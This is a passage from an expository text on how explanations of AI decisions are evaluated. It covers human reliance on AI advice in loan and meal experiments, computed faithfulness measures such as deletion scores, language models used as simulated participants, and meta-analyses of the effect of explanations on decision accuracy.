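Team accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and all five did worse than the AI alone. The explanations affected how long people took, and they also changed people's decisions a great deal, which accuracy alone would not show. Every group with explanations switched answers far more often and gave up more of its right answers. People with the GPT-4 chatbot kept only about one in nine of their right answers. After a disagreement with the AI, no group was right much more than half the time.

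The ratios are imprecise because the AI was wrong on only three of the ten applications. Each person's relative self-reliance therefore depends on at most three decisions, and it is undefined for anyone whose first answer was wrong on all three. Still, the drop is too large and consistent to be due to chance.

He and colleagues suspect that the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding. They write in their summary that the chatbot improved understanding compared with the dashboard, but they found no significant difference in how well people felt they understood the system. The GPT-4 group did worst on the study's "objective" measure of understanding, which compared the three features each participant considered most important with the ones the model relied on most. That measure is debatable, since a person can know what a model relies on and sensibly give weight to something else.

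### Why people follow advice they don't trust

Some studies give people a trust questionnaire instead of counting their decisions, assuming that people follow what they trust. But a loan officer may follow advice he doesn't trust because he is tired or because, as Schemmer and colleagues point out, it still seems the best option available. He may also trust the model overall but rightly overrule its refusal of Maria's loan, because he knows she is about to start a better-paid job that isn't in her file.

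Schoeffer and colleagues say that time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect reliance, and conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

Experiments confirm that people's stated trust in an AI can differ from their reliance on it. In the hotel-review study, people who saw highlighted words switched to correct advice more often, but their average trust rating was 4.40 out of 7, against 4.45 for those who saw none. In the loan study, the switch fraction nearly doubled with explanations, but only one of three trust scales, about whether the AI was understandable and predictable, showed a significant difference. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its advice, so their answers accounted for about 18 per cent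 of the variation in their behaviour. A trust questionnaire is a weak guide to what people will do, and researchers who want to measure reliance have to count decisions.

### How well could anyone have done?

How good a team accuracy of 81 per cent is depends on what accuracy was possible. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) calculate a lower and an upper limit to compare such scores with. The lower limit, the rational baseline, is the best score for someone who must follow the same source every time. For the 100 loans it is 80, from always following the AI. The upper limit, the rational benchmark, is the expected score of someone who chooses between the two answers case by case and uses the available information perfectly. For the loans it can be at most 93, because both answers are wrong in seven cases. It may well be lower, since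 some of the AI's mistakes may be indistinguishable from its correct answers.

Guo and colleagues then divide the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. To separate the two, they calculate the best possible score for someone who switches exactly as often as the participants did.

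With explanation A, the officers switched 35 times, although the AI was right in only 28 of the disagreements. The best anyone could do with 35 switches is to accept all 28 pieces of good advice and 7 bad ones, which gives 52 + 28 + 6 = 86 right. If 93 is the upper limit, the officers lost 7 points by switching too often and another 6, from 86 down to 80, by switching in the wrong cases. With explanation B they switched 24 times, which could have given 52 + 24 + 13 = 89. They lost 4 points by switching too seldom and 8 by choosing badly. (The framework reports these as fractions of the 13 points between the two limits.)

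Discrimination loss is easy to misread because it depends partly on how often people follow the AI. It is higher for explanation B, even though B's officers were better at telling good advice from bad. People who nearly always follow the AI have few chances to misjudge which advice to follow, and someone who always followed it would have no discrimination loss.

Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed because people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues used the method to reanalyse the logic questions from that work and found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. If that is right, making people more sceptical in general would hardly help, and they need explanations that reveal particular mistakes. The upper limit used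 in the main calculation exaggerates what people could have achieved, because it assumes they could know the better choice for every question, but a more cautious calculation led to the same conclusions.

The same reanalysis showed that Lai and Tan's study of fake reviews had little chance of finding complementary performance. The AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfect decision-maker would have gained little from their answers.

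### Is it the explanation that accuracy measures?

Decisions are an imperfect measure of an explanation because they also depend on the task, the person's skill and the interface. Randomly choosing which officers see the explanation solves part of this problem. The groups should then be alike in everything else, so a difference in accuracy larger than chance would produce must come from what the bank showed them. But the size of the difference may depend more on the task than on the explanation.

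Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, argue mathematically that an explanation gives no new information to a perfect reasoner who already has the case and the model's output, because a program computes the explanation from those two things. An explanation can help real people only because they fail to use all the information in front of them, so how much it can help depends on how much they miss. They recommend estimating this possible benefit before running a study, first from data about the task and then from a small trial in which people decide without explanations.

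The method shows that most of the explanations Bansal and colleagues gave for book and beer reviews contained almost nothing useful that people weren't already using. Their effects on accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 points. A different explanation of the same kind would probably not have helped either, so the result is weak evidence against explanations in general.

Lai and Tan's study of fake reviews found the opposite, because people were poor at the task and had much room to improve. Heatmaps of the words that influenced the model raised people's accuracy by 10 points, but heatmaps of random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlap. The random heatmaps contained no information about the model's reasons, so most of the improvement can't have come from explaining those reasons. Any highlighting may have made the AI's advice look more authoritative, and following this AI more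 often was bound to improve people's accuracy.

Results may also depend on the participants' skill. In 20 of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices. An explanation that points out a large loan and a low income may improve a novice's decisions but add nothing to what an experienced loan officer already knows. The interface also affected reliance in the loan experiment. Relative self-reliance was 0.29 with the dashboard and 0.11 with the GPT-4 chatbot, although both drew on the same five kinds of explanation. A test of the chatbot alone would not have shown whether the explanations or the conversational format caused the low score.

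Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. The bank loses far more if it lends £15,000 and never gets it back than if it turns away a good customer and forgoes the interest. Guo and colleagues therefore score each decision by its consequences. Two explanations that lead to equally accurate decisions can then get quite different scores.

Even a real improvement in people's decisions does not prove that they received a good explanation of the AI. For the logic questions, Bansal and colleagues took their written arguments from a test-preparation book or made them up. The arguments were about the questions and did not describe how the AI had reached its answers. If they had improved people's accuracy, they would have done so without explaining the AI. In Lai and Tan's study, people decided better when they saw the AI's overall accuracy than when they saw heatmaps. Knowing the overall accuracy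 helps people decide how far to follow the AI, but it gives no reason for any single answer.

This hardly matters to a bank that wants better lending, since it can use whatever works, including explanations designed for the purpose. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) adapted SHAP to highlight information that people had failed to use in their own decisions. Predictions with these explanations reduced errors, compared with people deciding without AI, by more than predictions with ordinary SHAP did. An officer who has read Maria's file already knows that her income is low for the loan she wants, so he would gain more from a display that pointed to something he had overlooked.

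## Checking whether one measure can stand in for another

To find out whether explanations improve lending decisions, Maria's bank needs many hours of its officers' time and a set of old loans that includes enough of the model's mistakes to show who catches them. A questionnaire takes minutes, and a computed score needs no participants. Researchers therefore often use an easier measure in place of a harder one. If the bank is choosing between two explanations, the easier measure only has to give a better score to the one that leads to better decisions, even if its numbers differ from those of the harder measure.

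### Ratings and predictions in place of decisions

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested two such substitutions with a simulated AI that assessed photographs of meals. For each of 24 plates, the AI answered whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. Some explanations gave examples, showing four other plates that the AI classed as similar. Others gave what the researchers thought of as rules, listing the main ingredients the AI had recognised. Everyone who saw explanations got 12 plates with each kind. The researchers scripted the AI to be wrong about a quarter of the plates, for instance because it had misidentified apples and beetroot as avocado and bacon.

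In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. They could see each plate's true fat content, so they didn't need to know anything about nutrition. In the other, 102 people judged the plates themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, 19 saw only the recommendation, and 18 had no AI.

| | Examples | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction task: trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
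| Prediction task: people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Prediction task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Decision task: trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Decision task: people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People trusted and preferred examples in the prediction task, but rules in the decision task. A designer who ran only the prediction task would therefore have concluded that people want examples. If the designer had instead run the decision task and chosen rules based on the ratings alone, users would have missed more of the AI's mistakes.

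Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is mental effort. In the prediction task, people had to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, and they found the rules more demanding, so they preferred the examples. In the decision task, people could ignore the explanation and accept the recommendation. The researchers suspect that many did so when checking the ingredients seemed like hard work, and that the rules may also have made the AI look more competent. When 11 other people did the decision task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the examples, as in the prediction task. Talking aloud may have made them study the explanations, but they were mostly graduate students rather than online workers, which could also account for the difference.

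The team repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results, so the reversal is probably not a fluke. But it is based on few answers. Each person saw only about three of the AI's mistakes with each kind of explanation, which gives roughly 195 answers per kind. The gap between 63 and 48 per cent is a difference of about 29 answers.

The measures also agreed on more than the paper's title suggests. People predicted the AI equally well with examples and rules, and their overall accuracy in the decision task did not differ significantly. Ratings and accuracy also both favoured giving explanations. People who saw them trusted the AI more than those who saw only recommendations (3.56 against 3.17) and were right more often (74 per cent against 68). The difference in accuracy is less certain than its p-value of 0.02 implies, because the calculation treats 2,016 answers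 from 84 people as independent.

The experiments show that ratings can mislead a designer choosing between two explanations, but not how often this happens, because they compared only one pair.

### Perceived understanding in place of actual understanding

*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (Waterschoot and Tintarev, 2025) tested how well 271 people understood a system that chooses a restaurant for five friends. Participants saw the friends' ratings of ten restaurants and the system's choice. The system used one of three methods. The additive method picks the restaurant with the highest total rating. Least misery picks the one whose lowest rating is highest, to avoid a restaurant that any friend strongly dislikes. Approval voting picks the one with the most ratings above 3. About a third of the participants got no explanation, a third got a sentence, and a third got a sentence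 and a chart.

After six practice rounds, participants rated two statements about their own understanding, such as "I can predict how the model will behave". They then answered six test questions, in which they predicted the system's choice, worked out what would change it, or judged whether a given choice was correct. Finally, they rated the two statements again.

Explanations had no significant effect on either perceived or actual understanding. This apparent agreement is weak evidence that one measure can replace the other, because there was no effect to detect. People without an explanation already did well, probably because they could work out the method from the friends' ratings.

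In the test, people did significantly better with the least misery method than with approval voting. In the ratings, people felt they understood the additive method significantly better than approval voting. A different method thus stood out on each measure, though the additive and least misery methods did not differ significantly on either. A designer could have used the ratings to learn that approval voting was a poor choice, but not to find the best method.

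Perceived understanding also fell after the test, presumably because people had struggled with some of the questions. For example, they could work out what would change the system's choice only about half the time. How closely ratings match actual understanding may therefore depend on whether researchers ask for them before or after the test. Waterschoot and Tintarev used the later ratings and did not report how strongly individuals' ratings correlated with their test scores.

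Baer and colleagues compared people's ratings of explanations with their test scores in an experiment using line charts and highlights of varying faithfulness. After predicting the AI's decisions on 20 charts, the 200 participants rated five statements about the explanations, including whether they understood how the AI worked. Overall, the ratings correlated with one another at between 0.65 and 0.83, but with test scores at no more than 0.24. A correlation of 0.24 means the ratings account for about 6 per cent of the variation in scores. When the highlights were fully correct, the correlations with scores rose to between 0.28 and 0.43. At lower levels of correctness, most were close to zero.

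Baer and colleagues suggest that ratings may be least informative where they would matter most, but chance explains part of this pattern. In the two groups with the worst highlights, people predicted 54 and 53 per cent of decisions correctly, hardly better than guessing. If everyone guessed on 20 questions with two possible answers, their scores would have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was about 13 in both groups, so most of the variation in scores was luck, which no rating can correlate with.

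The average ratings in those groups are stronger evidence against using ratings in place of scores. In the two groups, 40 and 37 per cent of people still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59 per cent of those with perfect highlights. In the group whose highlights were 85 per cent correct, scores varied much more than luck would explain, yet most of the correlations were close to zero, which also counts against the ratings. But with 51 people in that group, each correlation has a margin of error of nearly 0.3 either way.

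Perceived and actual understanding can even move in opposite directions. *Better Together?* (2024) cites research in which detailed explanations of a model's workings improved people's test results but lowered their ratings of their own understanding. The paper suggests also asking people how much information they think is available. A loan officer who has seen only Maria's two weights may feel that he understands the model. If he then sees hundreds of its rules, he will know more but also realise how much he doesn't know. A bank that used his ratings to choose between the two explanations would keep the less informative one.

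### How deletion scores work

Computed measures would save the most money if they could replace tests that involve people. One of the most common is the deletion score, which measures faithfulness. It is based on the assumption that if an explanation correctly identifies the parts of the input a model relies on, removing them should make the model's prediction worse.

Suppose a model is 90 per cent confident that a photograph shows a robin, and two heatmaps disagree about which parts of the picture mattered. A researcher greys out the quarter of the picture that the first map ranks as most important and runs the model again. She repeats this with the next quarter, and so on until the whole picture is grey. She then does the same with the second map.

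| Share of the picture hidden | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence, first map | 90% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Model's confidence, second map | 90% | 75% | 50% | 20% | 5% |

The score is the area under the line through these points on a graph. It is 0.29 for the first map and 0.48 for the second. A lower score is better because the confidence should drop early, so the first map does better on this measure. The insertion score instead starts with a blank picture and restores the most important parts first, so a higher score is better.

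Some research on text reverses the deletion scale, so that a higher score is better. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), for example, removes 5 per cent of a text at a time and records how likely the model is to change its answer. Anyone comparing deletion scores from two papers has to check whether a high or low score is better in each.

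The main flaw is that the model was not trained on pictures of robins with a grey patch over the breast. Its confidence may fall because the hidden part mattered or because the picture is unlike any in its training data. The same problem arises with loan applications. If a researcher replaces an applicant's age with a typical value but leaves her 40 years of employment unchanged, the model scores a person who could not exist.

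*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes several attempts to fix this problem. One, ROAR, retrains the model on pictures with parts missing, so that such pictures no longer differ from its training data. But the retrained model may learn from the shapes of the missing parts, since a bird-shaped hole is a good clue that the picture shows a bird. A later method, ROAD, fills the holes with estimated pixels instead of retraining the model.

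These repairs have not produced agreement. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) found that ROAR, ROAD, deletion and insertion often rank the same explanation methods differently. It also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong way of drawing heatmaps that can outscore leading methods on existing measures of faithfulness.

A deletion test can also work properly and still mislead its reader. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is linked to blood pressure but equally common at every age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model compares a patient's pressure with what is normal for her age. If a researcher replaces her age, the model's estimate changes, so the test correctly rates age as important to the model. But a doctor who reads that age was important may wrongly conclude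 that older people are more likely to have the disease.

### Forty-one groups of computed measures

Deletion is one of many families of measures. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations without participants, and merged measures that work in similar ways into 41 groups. They sort the groups partly by which of seven qualities each is meant to capture, including faithfulness, brevity, plausibility and the speed of the method.

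Dembinsky and colleagues still regard tests with people as the best way to find out whether explanations help them. They want computed measures for faithfulness, because a viewer who sees a heatmap highlight the snow behind a husky can't tell whether the heatmap is wrong or the model really relied on the snow.

Even measures of faithfulness can contradict one another. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove this for three common ones, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency, in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Comprehensiveness is how far the model's score falls when a researcher removes the reasons an explanation cites, and sufficiency is how much of the score remains when she keeps only those reasons.

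In another hypothetical case, the bank refuses an applicant named Tom, whose estimated risk is 40 per cent. He has a low income, missed payments and a court judgment for debt. The researcher compares two explanations that each give one reason, and she replaces any information she removes with typical values.

| Reason cited | Estimate without it | Estimate with it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 38% | 30% |
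| Low income | 31% | 14% |

Low income is the better explanation by comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the estimate by 9 points, while removing the missed payments lowers it by only 2. The second drop is small because the court judgment, which remains, has much the same effect in the model as the missed payments. The missed payments are the better explanation by sufficiency, because they alone would put Tom's estimate well above the bank's limit of 20 per cent.

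Both calculations are correct. Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. An explanation can be accurate only if its meaning is definite, and "because of your missed payments" could mean that Tom's estimate depends on them or that they are enough to explain it. We have to choose between these meanings based on how the explanation will be used. An adviser helping Tom lower his estimate by changing one thing needs comprehensiveness. A developer who wants to know whether missed payments alone can get an application rejected needs sufficiency.

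The law narrows the choice for refusal letters, but not to a single method. US rules require the reasons to be factors the lender "actually considered or scored". The official guidance lets lenders choose the reasons by comparing the applicant either with all applicants or with those who only just passed, and these comparisons can produce different reasons.

### Do computed scores predict results with people?

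In a 2021 experiment that Baer and colleagues describe, Nguyen and colleagues found no relationship between the computed scores of heatmaps and how well people classified images with an AI's help. People often succeeded even when the heatmap highlighted the wrong place, probably because they could recognise the object themselves.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) removed that shortcut in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* by having people predict the model's output instead of naming the object. They recruited 1,150 people for three tasks. In the first, a model told huskies from wolves by the background of the picture. In the second, a model sorted leaves that most people can't tell apart. The third used everyday photographs, half of which the model had got wrong. Participants studied up to 15 pictures with heatmaps, then predicted the model's output for new pictures without heatmaps.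 A control group got heatmaps unrelated to the model.

A heatmap's usefulness score was people's accuracy after seeing it, divided by the accuracy of people who had studied the pictures without heatmaps. A score of 1 means the heatmap made no difference.

| Heatmap method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
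| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Uninformative control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM was the most useful of the six real methods for huskies and wolves and the least useful for everyday photographs. None of the faithfulness scores appeared to predict when a method would help. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which presents the comparison across all three tasks, suggests that too much attention to faithfulness may even make explanations less useful. Six methods are limited evidence for this. A correlation across six points has to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant, so a fairly strong relationship within one task could easily have been missed.

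A plausible, non-statistical explanation for the failure with everyday photographs is that a heatmap shows which parts of the image the model used, but not which features of those parts mattered. If a model confuses two kinds of dog because of the shape of their ears, even a perfectly faithful map will highlight the ears and leave the viewer to guess whether their shape, colour or size caused the mistake.

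*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared all three kinds of measure in one experiment. Its 166 participants, all graduates in information technology, saw heatmaps made by LIME, Grad-CAM or Guided Backpropagation, which mostly picks out edges. Among other things, they had to estimate how accurately the model recognised different kinds of object. Their ratings of trust and satisfaction did not differ between the three methods, but their estimates were best with Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation scored best on the computed measures.

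Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that Guided Backpropagation would do best on both ratings and tests. If they had used only the computed measures, they would have recommended it. Some computed scores correlated with people's understanding, but often in a direction that made little sense.

These studies compared ready-made methods, whose heatmaps differ in colour, detail and complexity as well as in faithfulness. If the differences in faithfulness were small, the other differences could have hidden their effect. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the faithfulness of the highlights. People's accuracy fell from 69 to 54 per cent when 30 per cent of the highlighted area was in the wrong place, so faithfulness affects understanding when it varies enough.

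### Language models as simulated participants

Some newer studies use language models in place of human participants. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated one user study of counterfactual and causal explanations with seven language models and reproduced most of its conclusions. *ConSim* (2025) used language models to test whether explanations help a reader predict a classifier's outputs, in experiments too large for human participants. It presents the results as an approximation that can justify a later study with people.

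*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) is the broadest test so far. They adapted five published studies and gave them to 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus. For four of the studies, they compared the models' ranking of the explanations with the human ranking, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when they are exactly reversed.

| What the original study measured | Explanations or conditions compared | Average correlation |
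|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of seeing a recommended film | 6 | 0.76 |
| What people learned from explanations | 3 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy of decisions with an AI's advice | 3 | 0.67 |
| How much people improved a model | 3 | 0.57 |
| Willingness to follow advice after a loan refusal | 200 plans | 0.51 |

Kenny and colleagues report that all 14 models were positively aligned with the human results overall. This result is real but weaker than it looks, because three explanations can be ranked in only six ways. A random ranking has a one-in-two chance of correlating positively with the human ranking and a one-in-six chance of matching it exactly.

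The loan figure measures how strongly each model preferred plans that required smaller changes, not how closely its answers matched people's answers to the same plans. The highest value for any model was 0.76. People in the original study had only a moderate preference for such plans, so a model with a higher figure may be less like them.

The human rankings are uncertain too. In the learning study, people who got counterfactual explanations scored 63.6 per cent, those who got causal ones 61.4, and those with neither 59.0. Another group of people might have produced a different order. Kenny and colleagues treat the human order as fixed, so their margins of error cover only the variation in the language models' answers.

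They also explain that a simulated ranking should be correct, even if the language model misjudges how well people will do, provided that it misjudges each explanation by about the same amount. If it overestimates scores with causal explanations by 3 points more than scores with counterfactual ones, the order reverses, because the gap between them is only 2.2 points. If the gap were 20 points, the same error would not change the order. Simulated participants are therefore most reliable when one explanation is much better than another, which a small study with people would also reveal.

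A language model that matches people's results on one task may not match them on another. Claude 4.8 Opus's ranking matched the human ranking perfectly in the learning and decision studies, but the correlation was −0.5 in the study of improving a model. Collecting more answers from the language model might not correct this, because it only makes the language model's own ranking more stable. Kenny and colleagues recommend using simulations to shortlist explanations before testing them with people.

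### A faulty measure or a different construct

When two measures disagree, one may be faulty, or both may accurately measure different things. In the meal experiments, people trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients but were worse at catching its mistakes. Nothing in the experiments suggests that they misreported their trust. Both results can be true because trust and accuracy are different constructs, so it would be a mistake to infer one from the other.

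Fake-CAM's maps are wrong by design, so a measure of faithfulness that ranks them above real ones is clearly faulty. The results on everyday photographs suggest that even a flawless measure of faithfulness would not predict usefulness, because a heatmap can be accurate and still leave out what the viewer needs. Both readings are therefore partly right about computed scores. Tom's refusal is a different case, in which two measures share a name and neither is faulty, but nobody has specified exactly what they should measure.

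One way to expose a faulty measure is to test it where the right answer is known. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) did this for written explanations by language models. The researchers edited the information stored in a model to establish which explanations were faithful to it, then checked whether each measure scored those explanations higher. No measure beat the 50 per cent baseline for every model and task. The most reliable one beat it significantly in five of eight tests.

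A bank could run a similar check with people by shuffling the weights in some of its explanations. If officers predict the model's decisions just as well with shuffled weights as with real ones, either the test is faulty or the real weights didn't help. If they are just as satisfied with the shuffled weights, the questionnaire may still be accurate, because people can be satisfied with meaningless explanations.

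To show that two measures capture different constructs, researchers need at least two instruments for each construct. Suppose the bank gives its officers two tests of understanding and two satisfaction questionnaires. If the two tests correlate with each other at 0.7, as do the two questionnaires, but the tests correlate with the questionnaires at only 0.2, then all four instruments probably work and measure two different things. If the two tests correlate with each other at only 0.2, there is already a problem with measuring understanding, whatever the questionnaires show.

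Shanklin and colleagues cite *Sanity checks for saliency metrics*, which applied reliability tests from psychology to measures of a heatmap's faithfulness and found that the measures did not capture the same notion. Tests of understanding can also disagree. Among Baer and colleagues' participants who were given perfect highlights, only 12 of the 23 who predicted best could name the pattern that the AI used.

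Such comparisons also need more explanations than most researchers have tested. The meal experiments compared two kinds, and Kares and colleagues compared three. With three explanations, two unrelated measures will agree on the best one a third of the time by chance.

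## Combining the results of many studies

In some experiments, explanations improve people's decisions. In others they make no difference, and in a few they make decisions worse, so someone who read only one study could easily draw the wrong conclusion. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into a single estimate and measures how much those results vary.

### Putting results on one scale

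Because studies use different tests, researchers first convert each result into a standardised mean difference:

standardised mean difference = (average with explanations − average without) / standard deviation of individual scores

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) pooled nine articles. In one of them, people chose insulin doses with an AI's advice. Those who also saw examples as explanations were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw only the advice. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, so the 8-point difference is about 1.4 standard deviations. A correction for small samples lowers this to 1.36.

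The next step is to average the results, giving more weight to the precise ones. The insulin comparison, with about two dozen people, got 4 per cent of the weight, while a comparison of 312 people got 16 per cent.

A weakness of the common scale is that the standard deviation depends partly on the length of the test. Suppose everyone is equally skilled and right 70 per cent of the time. Luck alone gives their scores a standard deviation of 14.5 points if each person makes 10 decisions, and 6.5 points if each makes 50. An explanation that adds 3 points to everyone's accuracy would then have an effect of 0.21 in the short test and 0.46 in the long one. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) point out that some studies measured accuracy on as few as 15 images and others on as many as 500, but their calculation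 does not correct for this difference.

Studies would disagree a little even if explanations always had the same effect, because each study has different participants. Heterogeneity is disagreement beyond what such chance would produce, and researchers usually report it as I², a percentage of the variation in results. They calculate it from Q, which adds up how far each result lies from the average, squared and relative to its own margin of error. With k results:

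I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

If chance were the only cause of disagreement, Q would be about k − 1, where k is the number of results, and I² would be about zero. With 68 results and a Q of 133.5, I² is (133.5 − 67)/133.5, or 50 per cent.

A prediction interval estimates the range in which the true effect in a new study would probably fall, so it shows how large the differences between studies are, which I² doesn't. When Schemmer and colleagues compared AI advice with and without explanations, I² was 57 per cent and the prediction interval ran from −0.59 to 0.74. A bank that added explanations to its system could therefore expect anything from a substantial loss to a substantial gain in performance.

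### Twenty-seven usable articles out of 235

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a larger analysis of the same question. Haag searched three databases and the citations in relevant articles, and found 235 reports of experiments that measured people's performance with feature-based, counterfactual or example-based explanations, but could use only 27 of them.

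Of the rest, 82 had no suitable control group and 47 had an unsuitable design, such as giving the same people several kinds of help in turn, which meant practice could affect later results. Another 37 did not measure the accuracy of yes-or-no decisions. In 19, people did not see the explanations during the task. Haag also excluded 15 reports in which people predicted the model's output, and 8 that lacked a standard deviation.

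The meta-analysis therefore covers only one measure, the share of yes-or-no decisions that people got right. This is probably the easiest measure to pool, because a right answer means much the same thing in every study. The tasks still vary widely, from judging whether a borrower will repay to picking edible mushrooms.

| People with AI advice and explanations, compared with | Results pooled | Participants | Effect (95% interval) | I² |
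|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with no help | 38 | 4,589 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 86% |
| People with AI advice only | 68 | 7,706 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 50% |

If the accuracy of officers at Maria's bank has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.52 is about 5 points and an effect of 0.09 is about 1 point. Most of the improvement comes from the advice. If the 1-point effect is real, it could still be worthwhile at a bank that decides 100,000 applications a year, because it would mean about a thousand more correct decisions.

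Haag graded the 33 studies in these articles with a checklist that medical researchers use to assess the risk of bias in randomised trials. Seventeen studies had a low risk of bias, twelve raised some concerns and four had a high risk. Common problems were that researchers did not describe how they had assigned people to groups, or that they removed participants afterwards.

In the comparison with AI advice alone, the effect was 0.05 in low-risk studies, which is not significant, and 0.28 in high-risk studies. The difference between the risk groups was significant. The middle group had an effect of 0.11 with a p-value of 0.02, but the reported interval (−0.04 to 0.25) includes zero, so it is unclear whether that result is significant. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant (interval −0.01 to 0.15).

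The better studies make a large average benefit from explanations very unlikely, but they do not show that explanations are useless. Their interval, −0.04 to 0.14, includes both zero and the overall estimate of 0.09.

The type of explanation made no significant difference. The effect was 0.11 for feature-based explanations, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the first differed significantly from zero, but this doesn't show that feature-based explanations work best. The interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could be better or worse. Haag suspects that the effect depends on how well an explanation fits the task. A counterfactual may help someone explore how a system works but only slow down someone who has to sort cases quickly.

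Much of the heterogeneity came from a few results. When Haag removed the five most extreme, I² fell from 50 to 15 per cent, while the effect hardly changed, at 0.10. Explanations therefore seem to have had a similar, small effect in most of the studies, although removing extreme results always makes the rest look more alike.

### Better than what?

In the earlier example, officers get 65 per cent of decisions right alone and 75 per cent with advice from a model that is right 80 per cent of the time. If explanations raise the 75 per cent to 76, a salesperson could truthfully tell the bank that explained advice improves the officers' accuracy by 11 percentage points. A critic could also truthfully say that the explanations add 1 point, or that the bank would gain 4 points by using the model alone.

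Published meta-analyses differ in the same way. The two by Vaccaro and colleagues cover AI help in general, with or without explanations. The newer one, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), uses AI agents to find and read studies of generative AI, and has pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. The table also includes *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), an earlier analysis of 14 papers.

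| Meta-analysis | Compared with people alone | Compared with people given AI advice only | Compared with the better of person and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues (2022) | 0.59 | 0.07 (not significant) | – |
| Haag (2024) | 0.48 | 0.09 (not significant) | – |
| Haag (2026) | 0.52 | 0.09 | – |
| Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) | 0.64 | – | −0.23 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) | 0.53 | – | −0.35 |

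Most of the apparent conflict is between columns, since the numbers within each column are similar. Only the middle column isolates the effect of explanations, because explanations are the only difference between its two groups.

The two analyses define the groups differently. Schemmer and colleagues counted the AI's confidence in its answer as an explanation, whereas Haag allowed it as part of plain advice. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, everyone who got advice also saw the AI's confidence, so Haag had an advice-only group to use from them but Schemmer and colleagues did not. Schemmer and colleagues therefore measured what people gain from any information beyond the bare answer, while Haag measured what they gain from reasons, sometimes on top of a confidence score.

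Haag's two analyses also show how little a change from "not significant" to "significant" can mean. Both estimated the effect of explanations at 0.09. In 2024 the interval was −0.01 to 0.18, and Haag concluded that explanations had no detectable effect. With more studies the interval narrowed to 0.01 to 0.16, and Haag concluded that explanations have a small effect.

Analyses of AI help in general seem to differ on whether explanations are useful. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that it made no significant difference whether the AI gave explanations. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over people working alone in experiments with explanations. But they were comparing different experiments, so the ones with explanations may also have had better AI or easier tasks. They describe the result as exploratory and do not treat it as evidence that explanations caused the larger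 gains.

In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) looked for another reason why results vary by reanalysing the 2024 data according to whether participants were told the right answer after each decision. People who had explanations but not this feedback did worse than the better of person and AI alone, by 0.31. People who had explanations and feedback did better by 0.30, although the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48.

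This makes sense, because people can't learn which explanations go with mistakes if nobody tells them when the AI was wrong. But only 10 of the 74 papers gave participants feedback in any condition, and none compared people who got it with people who didn't. Testing the idea requires an experiment that assigns feedback at random.

### How many people a study needs

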